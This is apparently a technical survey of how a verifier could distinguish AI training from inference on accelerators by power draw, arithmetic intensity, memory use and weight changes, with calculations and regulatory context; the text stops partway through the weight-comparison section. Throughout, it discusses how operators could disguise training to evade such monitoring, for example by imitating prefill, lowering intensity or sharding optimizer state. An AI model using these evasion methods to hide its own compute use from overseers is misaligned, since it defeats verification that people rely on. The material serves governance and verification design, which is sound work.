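# Hardware signatures that distinguish AI training from inference on accelerators

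## Training, serving and why a verifier wants to tell them apart

Companies build and run large AI models on accelerators, chips designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of these models' computation. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and one data center may hold tens of thousands of them. The same chip can be used for training or serving. Training means running a model in order to change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Serving, also called inference, means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs. Several proposals for governing AI would restrict or register large training runs but not serving. These proposals work only if someone other than the company can tell whether a chip is training or serving.

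That outside party is the verifier, which could be a regulator, an auditor or an inspector from another country. The operator is the party that runs the chips. Operators guard their code and data closely, so a verifier will often have to judge from the outside, using power draw, memory use or network traffic. An indicator is a measurable property proposed as a sign that a chip is training. The indicators follow from how training and serving work.

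### One training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Training happens in steps, and a large run has many thousands of them. Each step takes a batch of text through three stages.

In the **forward pass**, the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer. Most of a layer's work is one matrix multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the layer's input and W is its weights. At the end, the chips compare the model's predictions with the actual text and compute the loss L, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. The processors are busy throughout because each weight fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens. Memory also fills up because the chips keep many of the intermediate results for the next stage.

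The **backward pass** runs from the last layer to the first and computes how each weight should change. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, meaning how much the loss would move if that output moved slightly. Each layer then needs two products:

- ∂L/∂W = g xᵀ, the gradient for the layer's own weights
- ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ g, which goes to the layer before it

Both are ordinary matrix multiplications and run on the same circuits as the forward pass, but training also adds new traffic between chips. In a large run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the batch, so they have to combine their gradients before any group can update its weights. They do this with an all-reduce, in which many chips sum their numbers and each receives the total, or with a close variant. This exchange happens at every step and involves the whole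 run.

The **optimizer update** rewrites the weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Large models more often use Adam or one of its variants, which keep two running averages per weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run, the rule is:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

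Here g is the gradient for the single weight w, η sets the size of the change, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older values fade from the averages, and ε prevents division by zero. The averages m and v are the optimizer state, and they stay in memory for the whole run. The update involves little arithmetic, but it reads and writes every weight and both of its averages, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. The cycle then repeats with the next batch, at roughly the same time on all the chips.

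Some training changes far fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin added matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes y = Wx + BAx. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million weights. At a typical setting, where the short side of A and B is 16, the two together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. The forward pass and much of the backward pass remain, but optimizer state, weight writes (changes to the stored weights in a chip's memory) and gradient traffic shrink to the size of the added matrices. LoRA is still training, because it changes weights in order to change the model's behavior, but it is the clearest example of training without several of the usual signs.

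### One serving request

Serving a language model has two phases. In **prefill**, the chips process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel. This looks much like the forward pass of a training step, which also processes many tokens at once and keeps the processors close to fully busy. For every token, each layer also produces two short lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The chips store these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

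In **decode**, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights and the KV cache from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waiting by decoding for many users at once, so that one read of the weights produces tokens for all of them. Even so, decode tends to draw less power than prefill and to leave more of the processor idle.

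Neither phase changes the model's weights. There are no gradients or optimizer state, and the KV cache is the main thing that grows in memory. Traffic between chips also differs from training. A model too big for one chip is split across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. But groups of chips serving different users exchange little with each other, and what enters and leaves each group is mostly text. Load also rises and falls with demand.

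A chip running prefill is therefore hard to tell apart from one running a training forward pass by its arithmetic alone. The two differ mostly in what happens next, since inference goes on to generate tokens slowly, one at a time, while training computes gradients and updates the weights.

### Why rules treat them differently

The case for watching training is that it can produce models with new risks. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that novel capabilities are likely to appear first in models that take large amounts of computing power to train. Training at that scale also requires a great many chips working together for weeks or months, which few organizations can manage. Serving matters for safety too, since it determines how many copies of a model run and how fast, but a rule that stopped it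 would shut down products that customers already pay for and use.

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied this reasoning by requiring developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also set reporting duties for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

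Heim and colleagues estimate that performing 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the leading accelerator, running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. That looks somewhat high, since the same assumptions give roughly 38,000 chips at the H100's published peak for 16-bit arithmetic, about 989 trillion operations per second. Either figure describes a very large installation, but an operator could spend the same 90 days using it only to serve customers. Chip counts and hours therefore give the verifier an upper limit on how many operations went into training. The verifier needs to know how the operations divide between training and everything else only if that limit is above the threshold.

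The 10^26 figure outlived the order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, traces the high thresholds in later US bills back to it. In December 2026 three compute thresholds are in force:

- **California**, more than 10^26 operations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
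- **South Korea**, at least 10^26 operations, as reported in Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The act and its decree have applied since January 22, 2026. Computing power is only one of several conditions, and ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a model must meet all of them.
- **The European Union**, more than 10^25 operations. Above that level the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 27, 2026, keeps the original number.

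The European threshold is the lowest of the three and the most contested. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and member governments. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). New York and Illinois both use the Californian figure of 10^26, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028, though these test whether a developer follows its published safety framework.

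All of these laws attach duties to training above a certain size, but none limits how large the training can be, and they rely on developers to measure it. Ansari reviewed the EU, the US and the UK and found that none has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. California's legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its required annual review of the law's definitions, whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

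Stricter proposals would need much more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a design in which companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would shift capacity from research on new capabilities to other uses. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of a company's computing to 19 percent, while customer serving rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching the chips off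 depends on such checks, because the obvious way to cheat is to do prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Distinguishing training from serving would do only part of that job. Capabilities research also involves a lot of running models without changing them, and a chip does the same arithmetic whether it runs a model for a researcher or a customer. Some workloads, such as reinforcement learning, combine training with inference.

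### The proposed indicators

Two published lists cover most of the proposed ways to tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues tabulate what a cloud provider could observe about a customer's work and how hard each observation would be to evade. A later catalogue of ways to verify international AI agreements lists a similar set under a heading that calls the differences "speculative", and gives each a feasibility grade and a development time.

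| Indicator | What training should look like | Evasion, according to Heim and colleagues | Feasibility in the later catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and arrangement of chips | Thousands of linked accelerators | Highly difficult or impossible | Low, under 1 year |
| Hours in use | Long, continuous use | Highly difficult or impossible | Not listed |
| Power draw | High and sustained | Possible, at substantial cost | Medium, under 1 year |
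| Traffic between servers | Heavy, from sharing gradients | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | High, under 1 year |
| Traffic within servers | Patterns that reflect how the work is split | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | Medium, under 1 year |
| Processor and memory utilization | Steady, where serving varies | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | Medium, under 1 year |
| Numerical precision | Little difference from serving | Possible, perhaps at moderate cost | Low, under 1 year |
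| Weight writes | Repeated changes to stored weights | Difficult | Medium, under 3 years |

Heim and colleagues also list the training dataset and the workload's hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before a run). Either could show whether the workload is training or inference, but collecting them requires the customer's consent. The catalogue adds two more signs. One is simultaneous changes across many chips, as when a run begins or saves a copy of its weights. The other is the direction of data flow, since the backward pass in training sends gradients back through chips that data would cross in only one direction during serving. Neither list has a separate entry for optimizer state or arithmetic intensity (arithmetic operations performed per byte moved to or from memory), so a verifier would have to infer them from readings of memory and processor use.

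These grades are informed judgments, and neither list reports a test of its own. The most direct signs are the hardest to observe. Heim and colleagues think weight writes would be difficult to hide, because efficient training has to modify weights in memory, but they also say that nobody can currently observe them. The catalogue expresses uncertainty about how anyone would. Its outlook for blocking the backward pass on a chip is even worse. It grades that option low, estimates a development time of 2 to 15 years, and warns that it may be impossible because the mathematics so closely resembles that of other operations. The readings that a verifier could collect today, such as power and utilization, give no direct information about weights.

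### The tenant and the owner

The lists disagree sharply about the number of chips. Heim and colleagues regard it as nearly impossible to fake, while the catalogue grades it low. The lists differ because they were written with different operators in mind.

A **cloud tenant** rents chips and controls only the software that runs on them. The provider owns the building, power supply and network, and it already logs chip-hours and network use for billing and maintenance. A tenant can rewrite its program to change what gets recorded, but it cannot edit the records. Some tenants rent "bare-metal" machines, on which they supply all the software themselves. On these machines, the provider has trouble collecting utilization figures and on-chip counters (readings the accelerator reports about itself), but it still controls the network.

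A **hardware owner** controls the whole machine, including the firmware, the monitoring software and the wiring. Many leading developers are in this position or close to it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer running its own data center has an incentive to conceal its own activity, and they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection. On-chip counters are problematic evidence here because their designers built them for debugging, as Ansari points out, and did not make them resistant to tampering. An owner can also alter the report without changing the workload. In the international case, the owner may be a state that can present one very large run as many small, unrelated jobs, and an inspector can then learn very little from the chip count.

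Tenants can also split a training run across several providers. Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold makes this impractical. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the computing power of the last, so with a threshold just above what today's models use, a developer would need more than ten providers that each have enough capacity and don't share information with each other.

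How much a disguise costs the operator matters as much as whether it works. Heim and colleagues expect the lost efficiency to rule out many disguises on runs that already cost tens of millions of dollars. The catalogue says the operators of concern could afford a disguise that makes training 20 percent more expensive. Both may be right, because a 20 percent increase is significant for a company in a competitive market but might be negligible for a government that regards AI as a matter of national security.

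As a remedy, the catalogue proposes giving the verifier a better baseline. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code and record power and network readings while the operator runs the workloads it has declared. Later readings that matched this record would need no further checks, while a large difference would prompt the inspectors to examine the code again. The catalogue grades this as high, with a development time under two years, but says nobody knows how stable such records would be over time.

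### Detection rates and false alarms

Any such scheme misses some training and flags some permitted work. The **detection rate** is the share of training that the verifier flags, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of permitted work that it flags.

Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 workloads in a month, of which 20 are forbidden training and 980 are permitted serving. With a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the verifier catches 19 of the 20 training runs but also flags 49 innocent workloads, so 28 percent of the 68 flags are correct. The verifier's overall accuracy is 95 percent, lower than the 98 percent it would achieve by flagging nothing. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.5 percent, an inspector could work through the roughly 24 flags, about 5 of which would be innocent workloads.

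The example is close to the published numbers. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI workloads by model type with 95 percent accuracy, and they caution that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the consequence is reporting a customer to a regulator. They add that researchers mostly ran these workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations, so the data were cleaner than a real data center's. Accuracy measured on cooperative operators also doesn't apply to an operator who is hiding something. The relevant measure in that case is the detection rate against the particular disguise.

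Watching for longer helps less than it would if each day were an independent test, because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. With independent days, a 50 percent daily chance of catching a training run would rise to 99.9 percent over ten days. Longer monitoring also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a day, and treating the days as independent, about 60 percent of permitted workloads would set off at least one alarm over 90 days, so a verifier would have to wait for repeated flags before acting.

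## What calculation predicts about operations and arithmetic intensity

A verifier can calculate some of the differences between training and serving from a model's size and a chip's published specifications. The calculation uses the number of operations a workload performs per token and its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per byte moved.

### Operations per token

In the forward pass of a model with N weights, the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running sum, so each token takes about 2N operations. The backward pass takes about 4N, because it needs two matrix products per layer where the forward pass needs one. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, while serving takes about 2N in both prefill and decode. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count, and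 developers still use it to estimate the size of training runs.

The count leaves out most of the operations in attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, derives a figure of 6SdL operations per training token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model's layers and L is the number of layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and texts of 8,192 tokens, that adds about 4 percent to 6N. NVIDIA's benchmarking notes for the same model imply a total about 9 percent above 6N. The 6N rule is good enough for a legal threshold, though it would undercount a run on very long texts.

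Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion weights, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by 6 gives almost exactly the reported number of operations. Meta probably used the same rule, so the match doesn't independently confirm what the chips did. The chip-hours are more informative. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 342 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35 percent of the H100's peak.

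### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the threefold difference must reveal training. Computation takes energy, and the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can shift that energy around or train less, but can't remove the extra energy without giving up the weight updates.

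Inferring energy from operation counts is the weak step, because chips also use energy to move data. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that predicts the energy of AI workloads by adding up the energy each component uses. For the A100, the chip before the H100, it uses published figures of 0.70 picojoules for a 16-bit operation in the matrix circuits and about 105 picojoules for a byte from main memory. Fetching one byte therefore takes as much energy as about 150 operations. Each decode step fetches the whole model to produce one token per user, so with few users, arithmetic accounts for a small part of the energy.

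*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) reports energy measurements for two small models run on an A100 without batching, using vLLM, a common serving program. An output token took 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token, although both need about 2N operations. The paper's figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 joules to generate each token when the prompt was about 112,000 tokens long. Training the same model took at most about 0.25 joules per token, based on the chip-hours listed in the model card that Microsoft hosts, the H100's rated power and a training set of about 15 trillion tokens. In this extreme case, generating a token took more than 25 times as much energy as training on one.

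In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy used per token in serving by a factor of three to five. One model with 32 billion weights on a B200 used 0.15 joules per token for ordinary conversation and 0.31 for long reasoning problems, each at the largest batch that fit. A verifier therefore can't assume that serving uses a third of training's energy per token. That ratio fits best when comparing training with prefill, because arithmetic dominates both.

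A power meter measures joules per second, not joules per token, so it should not reveal that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second on a model with 70 billion weights. It can train on about 950 tokens per second or prefill about 2,860. Either way it does the same amount of arithmetic each second, so it should draw about the same power.

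Prefill can use an even larger share of a chip's peak arithmetic than training does. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), Pope, Douglas and colleagues reached 76 percent of peak when prefilling a model with 540 billion weights on Google's TPU v4 chips, about twice the share that Meta's training run achieved on H100s. Power readings are consistent with such heavy use. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of accelerators from several makers, reports that prefill drew 75 to 100 percent of rated power on every platform. In *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026), prefill on A100s drew less than the rated 400 watts for the shortest prompts but quickly reached that level as prompts grew.

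The energy argument works better as a way to check an operator's declared work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) distinguish the operations a chip performs from the useful work on a model, and note that calculating the useful work requires a count of tokens. If a verifier had a trustworthy count and knew the model, it could calculate how much energy the declared work should have used. Given a full description of the workload, Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of A100 runs with average errors of 3 to 7 percent. An operator that trained a model and declared the work as prefill would have used enough energy for about three times as many tokens as it had processed, so it would have to declare tokens it never processed to account for the difference.

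That check depends on logs the operator could falsify, and chip-hours cannot replace them. Karfakis and colleagues found that energy per chip differed by a factor of up to 6.6 between A100 runs of nearly equal length.

### The roofline model

Operations per token give the amount of work but not how busy the chip will be while doing it. That depends on whether memory can supply data fast enough. The workload's side of the comparison is its arithmetic intensity, I. The matching property of the chip, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls machine balance, is its peak operations per second divided by the bytes per second its memory can deliver. The roofline model combines the two:

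attainable operations per second = the smaller of P and I × W

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and W is its memory speed. Attainable speed rises with intensity up to the balance point, then stays constant. Work below that point is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives, while work above it is compute-bound and can run the circuits near their peak.

An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its compute and memory speeds balance at about 295 operations per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives balance points of 281 for the newer B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, so it balances at about 206. A workload at 250 operations per byte would be memory-bound on an H100 but compute-bound on an H200,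 so the verifier has to know which chip is running it.

Now suppose a server decodes for B users at once, with weights stored in 16 bits, or two bytes each. Ignoring the KV cache, one step reads 2N bytes of weights and performs 2N operations for each of the B tokens:

I = 2NB / 2N = B operations per byte

With one user, the arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte, and an H100 can use only about 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity. For a model with 8 billion weights, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds at full speed. The server would need about 295 users in a batch to reach the balance point, where the two times are equal.

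The same calculation for prefill gives an intensity about equal to the number of prompt tokens, because the accelerator reads the weights once for all of them. A 2,000-token prompt has an intensity almost seven times the H100's balance point.

Training a model with N weights on T tokens at a time takes 6NT operations. The chip reads the weights once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, then writes a gradient for each weight. At two bytes per value, this moves 6N bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is T operations per byte. Prefilling T tokens takes a third as many operations and moves a third as many bytes, so by this rough count, training on 2,000 tokens at a time has the same arithmetic intensity as prefilling 2,000 tokens.

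Real intensities are lower because intermediate results also pass through memory, but both workloads normally remain compute-bound. *QuantSpec* (2025) places every prefill operation it analyzed above the balance point, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) does the same for the initial training of large models. The exception within training is the optimizer update, which is limited by memory.

### How serving moves toward the training region

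Operators have a strong commercial reason to raise the intensity of decode, since idle arithmetic is wasted money. Larger batches are the main method, but the KV cache limits how much they help. Unlike the weights, each user's cache is separate, and the chip must read all of the caches at every step. Singh derives a formula that includes both. Applied to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, it gives these intensities for decode, in operations per byte:

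| Users in the batch | 1,000 tokens of context | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 30 | 23 | 10 |
| 256 | 163 | 51 | 11 |

All of these are below the H100's balance point of 295. Batching moves decode more than halfway to that point when contexts are short, but makes little difference when they are long, because most of the memory traffic then comes from reading the caches.

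Profiling on a real chip supports the calculated pattern. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2025) tested four models with up to 13 billion weights on an H100. Larger batches raised the intensity of the matrix multiplications but barely changed that of attention, and decode stayed memory-bound even at the largest batch that fit. For one model, going from 1 user to 256 raised output only about 34-fold. The models were smaller and older than those now in service, and newer designs with smaller caches should benefit more from batching.

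Speculative decoding raises intensity further. A method that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the weights is used for several tokens per user. *EfficientRollout* (2026) says this checking uses arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. In *PAPI* (2025), a proposal for chips that compute inside memory, the layers that hold most of the weights became compute-bound at a batch of 32 once the model checked more than six tokens at a time, while attention remained memory-bound. For Llama 3 70B, a batch of 64 users with 1,000 tokens of context and six tokens checked per pass would reach about 340 operations per byte by Singh's formula, assuming each pass reads the cache once. That is above the H100's balance point and in the same range as training.

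Rejected guesses also make it harder to distinguish inference, at 2N operations per token, from training, at 6N. If the model checks six tokens and keeps two, it performs 12N operations for two tokens of output, or 6N per token, the same as in training. A verifier that knew only the number of operations and the amount of text delivered to customers could mistake this server for one that is training a model.

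### From intensity to readings

Measured intensity can differ a lot from the calculated value. Matrix circuits work on blocks of fixed size, and when a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and performs the extra operations. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) profiled single-user decode on an H200 and counted about 8 operations per byte, where the useful work amounts to 1. On an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found that padding could inflate the operation count of small-batch decode by a factor of up to 64. These readings still fall below the balance point, so padding doesn't make such a server look like a training run, but a raw operation count can greatly overstate the work done on the model.

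Collecting these counts also adds a lot of running time. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of one profiler-based monitoring system at 1,200 to 5,300 percent of normal running time. Power takes much less overhead to read, but how well it indicates arithmetic intensity depends on the chip. In *The xPU-athalon*, decode drew 50 to 60 percent of rated power on the A100 and H100, but 80 percent on AMD's MI300. A Cerebras system drew its full rated power in both prefill and decode. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of image-and-text models on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board, found that average power stayed constant across inputs even though prefill was compute-bound and decode memory-bound.

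Memory traffic also uses power, so a chip can draw a lot of power at low arithmetic intensity. Ma and colleagues measured decode on an H200 at 147 to 292 watts, under half the chip's 700-watt rating, for single users and for larger batches with short outputs. When the chip ran conventional models with a large batch and very long outputs, it drew close to 700 watts. The table above suggests that this kind of work has a low intensity, far below that of training. High power draw therefore doesn't establish that a chip is doing compute-bound work, let alone training.

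### What intensity can and cannot separate

Arithmetic intensity is a good way to distinguish training from decode with small batches or long contexts. It doesn't distinguish training from prefill, and it becomes unreliable when decode is speculative and uses large batches and short contexts.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, including image classifiers and several sizes of GPT-2. The arithmetic intensity of 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the range they had found for training. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed memory-bound. The 35 percent depends on which configurations the researchers chose, so it isn't a false-alarm rate for a real data center. The models were also small, and the training used for comparison ran in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs mostly use shorter formats. But the calculation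 predicts the overlap between prefill and training, and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear in larger models.

The roofline model also gives a lower bound on the extra chip-hours needed to disguise training as ordinary decode by lowering its intensity. At 30 operations per byte, an H100 can reach only a tenth of its peak speed. Meta's run reached 35 percent, so the same training would take at least 3.4 times as many chip-hours. Disguising training as prefill doesn't require this slowdown, because the two already have similar intensities. Calculation can't show how often either disguise would be detected.

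Changes in a chip's power over time may reveal more than its average power. A chip that spends half its time at full power and half at 50 percent has the same average as one that stays at 75 percent. In training, the compute-bound passes can alternate with a lull for the gradient exchange and the optimizer update, at a nearly fixed interval. In NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, one training step took 12.8 seconds. An inference server switches between prefill and decode as requests arrive and finish, usually much less regularly.

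Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on this difference. Its first stage uses all the readings to determine whether a chip is doing AI work. Its second stage, which separates training from inference, uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. The researchers removed the levels because they vary between chips and an operator could imitate them. The second stage therefore relies on timing, although their argument emphasizes total energy.

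Timing has limits as well. A reading taken once per second averages over about 200 decode steps of the 8-billion-weight model above, and it misses the phases of a training step that lasts less than a second. Some serving software combines prefill and decode in the same pass, which blurs the change between them. Some operators run the two phases on separate chips, so a chip that only does prefill never slows down for decode. If that chip has a constant supply of requests, its power and utilization differ from a training chip's mainly in lacking the regular dip at the end of each training step.

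## What calculation predicts about memory

Training stores optimizer state and rewrites the weights, so a verifier could check how much of a chip's memory a workload uses and whether the stored weights change. Memory use is easy to read, but it is weak evidence of training. A change in the weights would be much stronger evidence, but it is hard to observe.

### The training memory budget

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimizer works in 32 bits because many updates are too small to register in 16. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, itemizes what this takes with the Adam optimizer. For each weight, the chips store:

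- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight used in the forward and backward passes
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for m, the running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for v, the running average of its square

The total is 16 bytes per weight, of which serving needs only the first 2. *ZeRO* counts the last three items, 12 bytes in all, as optimizer state, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention. *FP8-LM* (2023) also gets 16 bytes, but it leaves out the 16-bit weight and stores the gradient in 32 bits. *BAdam* (2024) includes both the 16-bit weight and a 32-bit gradient, and gets 18.

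Training a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.12 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight. Serving it takes 140 GB with 16-bit weights, or 35 GB if the operator compresses them to 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the training state would fill 14 H100s, while two are enough to serve the model at 16 bits and one is enough at 4 bits.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass leaves for the backward pass. Their size depends on the batch size and the length of the texts. Developers often discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per token from 6N to 8N. Scher and Thiergart note that this complicates any accounting of computing power, because an operator might report a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed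 1.5 × 10^25.

### Why total memory is a poor indicator

The KV cache can make up the eightfold difference in memory between inference and training. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, or about 0.33 MB per token for the whole model. The gap between 140 GB for inference and 1.12 TB for training therefore equals a cache of about 3 million tokens. Twenty-three users with 128,000 tokens of context each would need a cache nearly that large.

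The software also makes it hard to see how much memory a workload needs. Serving programs such as vLLM reserve most of a chip's memory at startup, before any user has sent a request. Training programs tend to keep memory they have finished using, because allocating it again takes time. A memory-use counter may read close to full in both cases.

Sharding, or dividing the stored numbers among many chips, can even leave each training chip holding less than an inference chip. The main idea in *ZeRO* is that chips training copies of the same model don't each need the full optimizer state. If 1,024 chips divide all 1.12 TB of training state evenly, each holds about 1.1 GB, or 1.4 percent of an H100's memory. When two chips serve the same model, each holds 70 GB of weights.

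Developers also have ordinary economic reasons to shrink the training state. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the software company Databricks that cuts Adam's memory requirement from 16 bytes per weight to 7 without reducing the model's quality. The method stores the two running averages in 8 bits each and the gradient in 16 bits, which leaves 3 bytes for the weight. Discarding each gradient as soon as the optimizer has used it lowers the total to 5 bytes. The method is meant to make training possible on less hardware, since at 16 bytes per weight even a model with 7 billion weights is impractical for researchers with less than about 100 GB of accelerator memory.

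Other methods also save memory. *FP8-LM* uses 8-bit and 16-bit formats to reach 6 bytes per weight. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, lists setups of a common Adam variant that take 8 to 10 bytes per weight, including gradients. *BAdam* trains every weight but updates only one block of the model at a time, so the 32-bit numbers exist only for that block. With D blocks of equal size, it needs 2 + 16/D bytes per weight. LoRA needs the full 16 bytes only for its added weights, which in the earlier example amount to 0.4 percent of the original number of weights.

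For a model with 70 billion weights, these methods give the following totals before activations or KV cache:

| Workload | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training, standard Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Training, compressed Adam state | 7 | 490 GB |
| Training, 8-bit and 16-bit formats | 6 | 420 GB |
| Training, compressed state and gradients discarded after use | 5 | 350 GB |
| Training, one of 80 layers at a time | 2.2 | 154 GB |
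| LoRA | about 2.1 | 144 GB |
| Serving, 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Serving, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 35 GB |

The two smallest training totals are within 10 percent of the total for serving at 16 bits. A chip with a small memory total may therefore still be training, and an operator whose training run has an unusually small state isn't necessarily hiding anything. Heim and colleagues expected this problem, and cite memory-saving training methods as an example of research that will keep changing what a training workload looks like from outside.

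Optimizer state would be better evidence if a monitor could identify it by its contents. The standard set-up stores two running averages, m and v, each with as many entries as there are weights. Because v averages squared gradients, it is never negative. Inference doesn't need similar arrays. But the monitor would have to read the operator's memory and know the number format, and compression or sharding would change what it found. Some optimizers keep only one average. There is no published detection rate for this approach.

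### How long the optimizer update takes

The memory budget also gives an estimate of how long each update takes. For each weight, the chip reads the 2-byte gradient and three 4-byte values (the master copy, m and v), then writes new versions of those three values and a new 2-byte weight. This moves 28 bytes per weight, 14 read and 14 written, and memory speed determines how long that takes.

The training state for 5 billion weights takes up 80 GB of an H200's 141 GB of memory. One update moves 140 GB, which takes about 29 milliseconds at the chip's rated memory speed of 4.8 TB per second. The real time should be somewhat longer, because memory rarely reaches its rated speed.

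The forward and backward passes for those 5 billion weights on 16,384 tokens would take about 1.2 seconds at 400 trillion operations per second, so the update would take up a little over 2 percent of the step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expected the update to show up as a quiet period in the chip's electric current.

The methods that save memory shorten this interval too. By the same count, an update with the 7-byte format moves about 12 bytes per weight and takes 12.5 milliseconds. If 1,024 chips share the state of a 70-billion-weight model, each has 68 million weights to update, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds. A LoRA update on the 5-billion-weight example would take about 0.1 milliseconds. For updates this short, fixed delays such as starting the program on the chip may matter more than memory speed.

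### Checking whether the weights have changed

A more direct approach is to compare the weights at two different times. They should change after every update in training, but stay bit-for-bit identical in ordinary serving as long as the same model is loaded.

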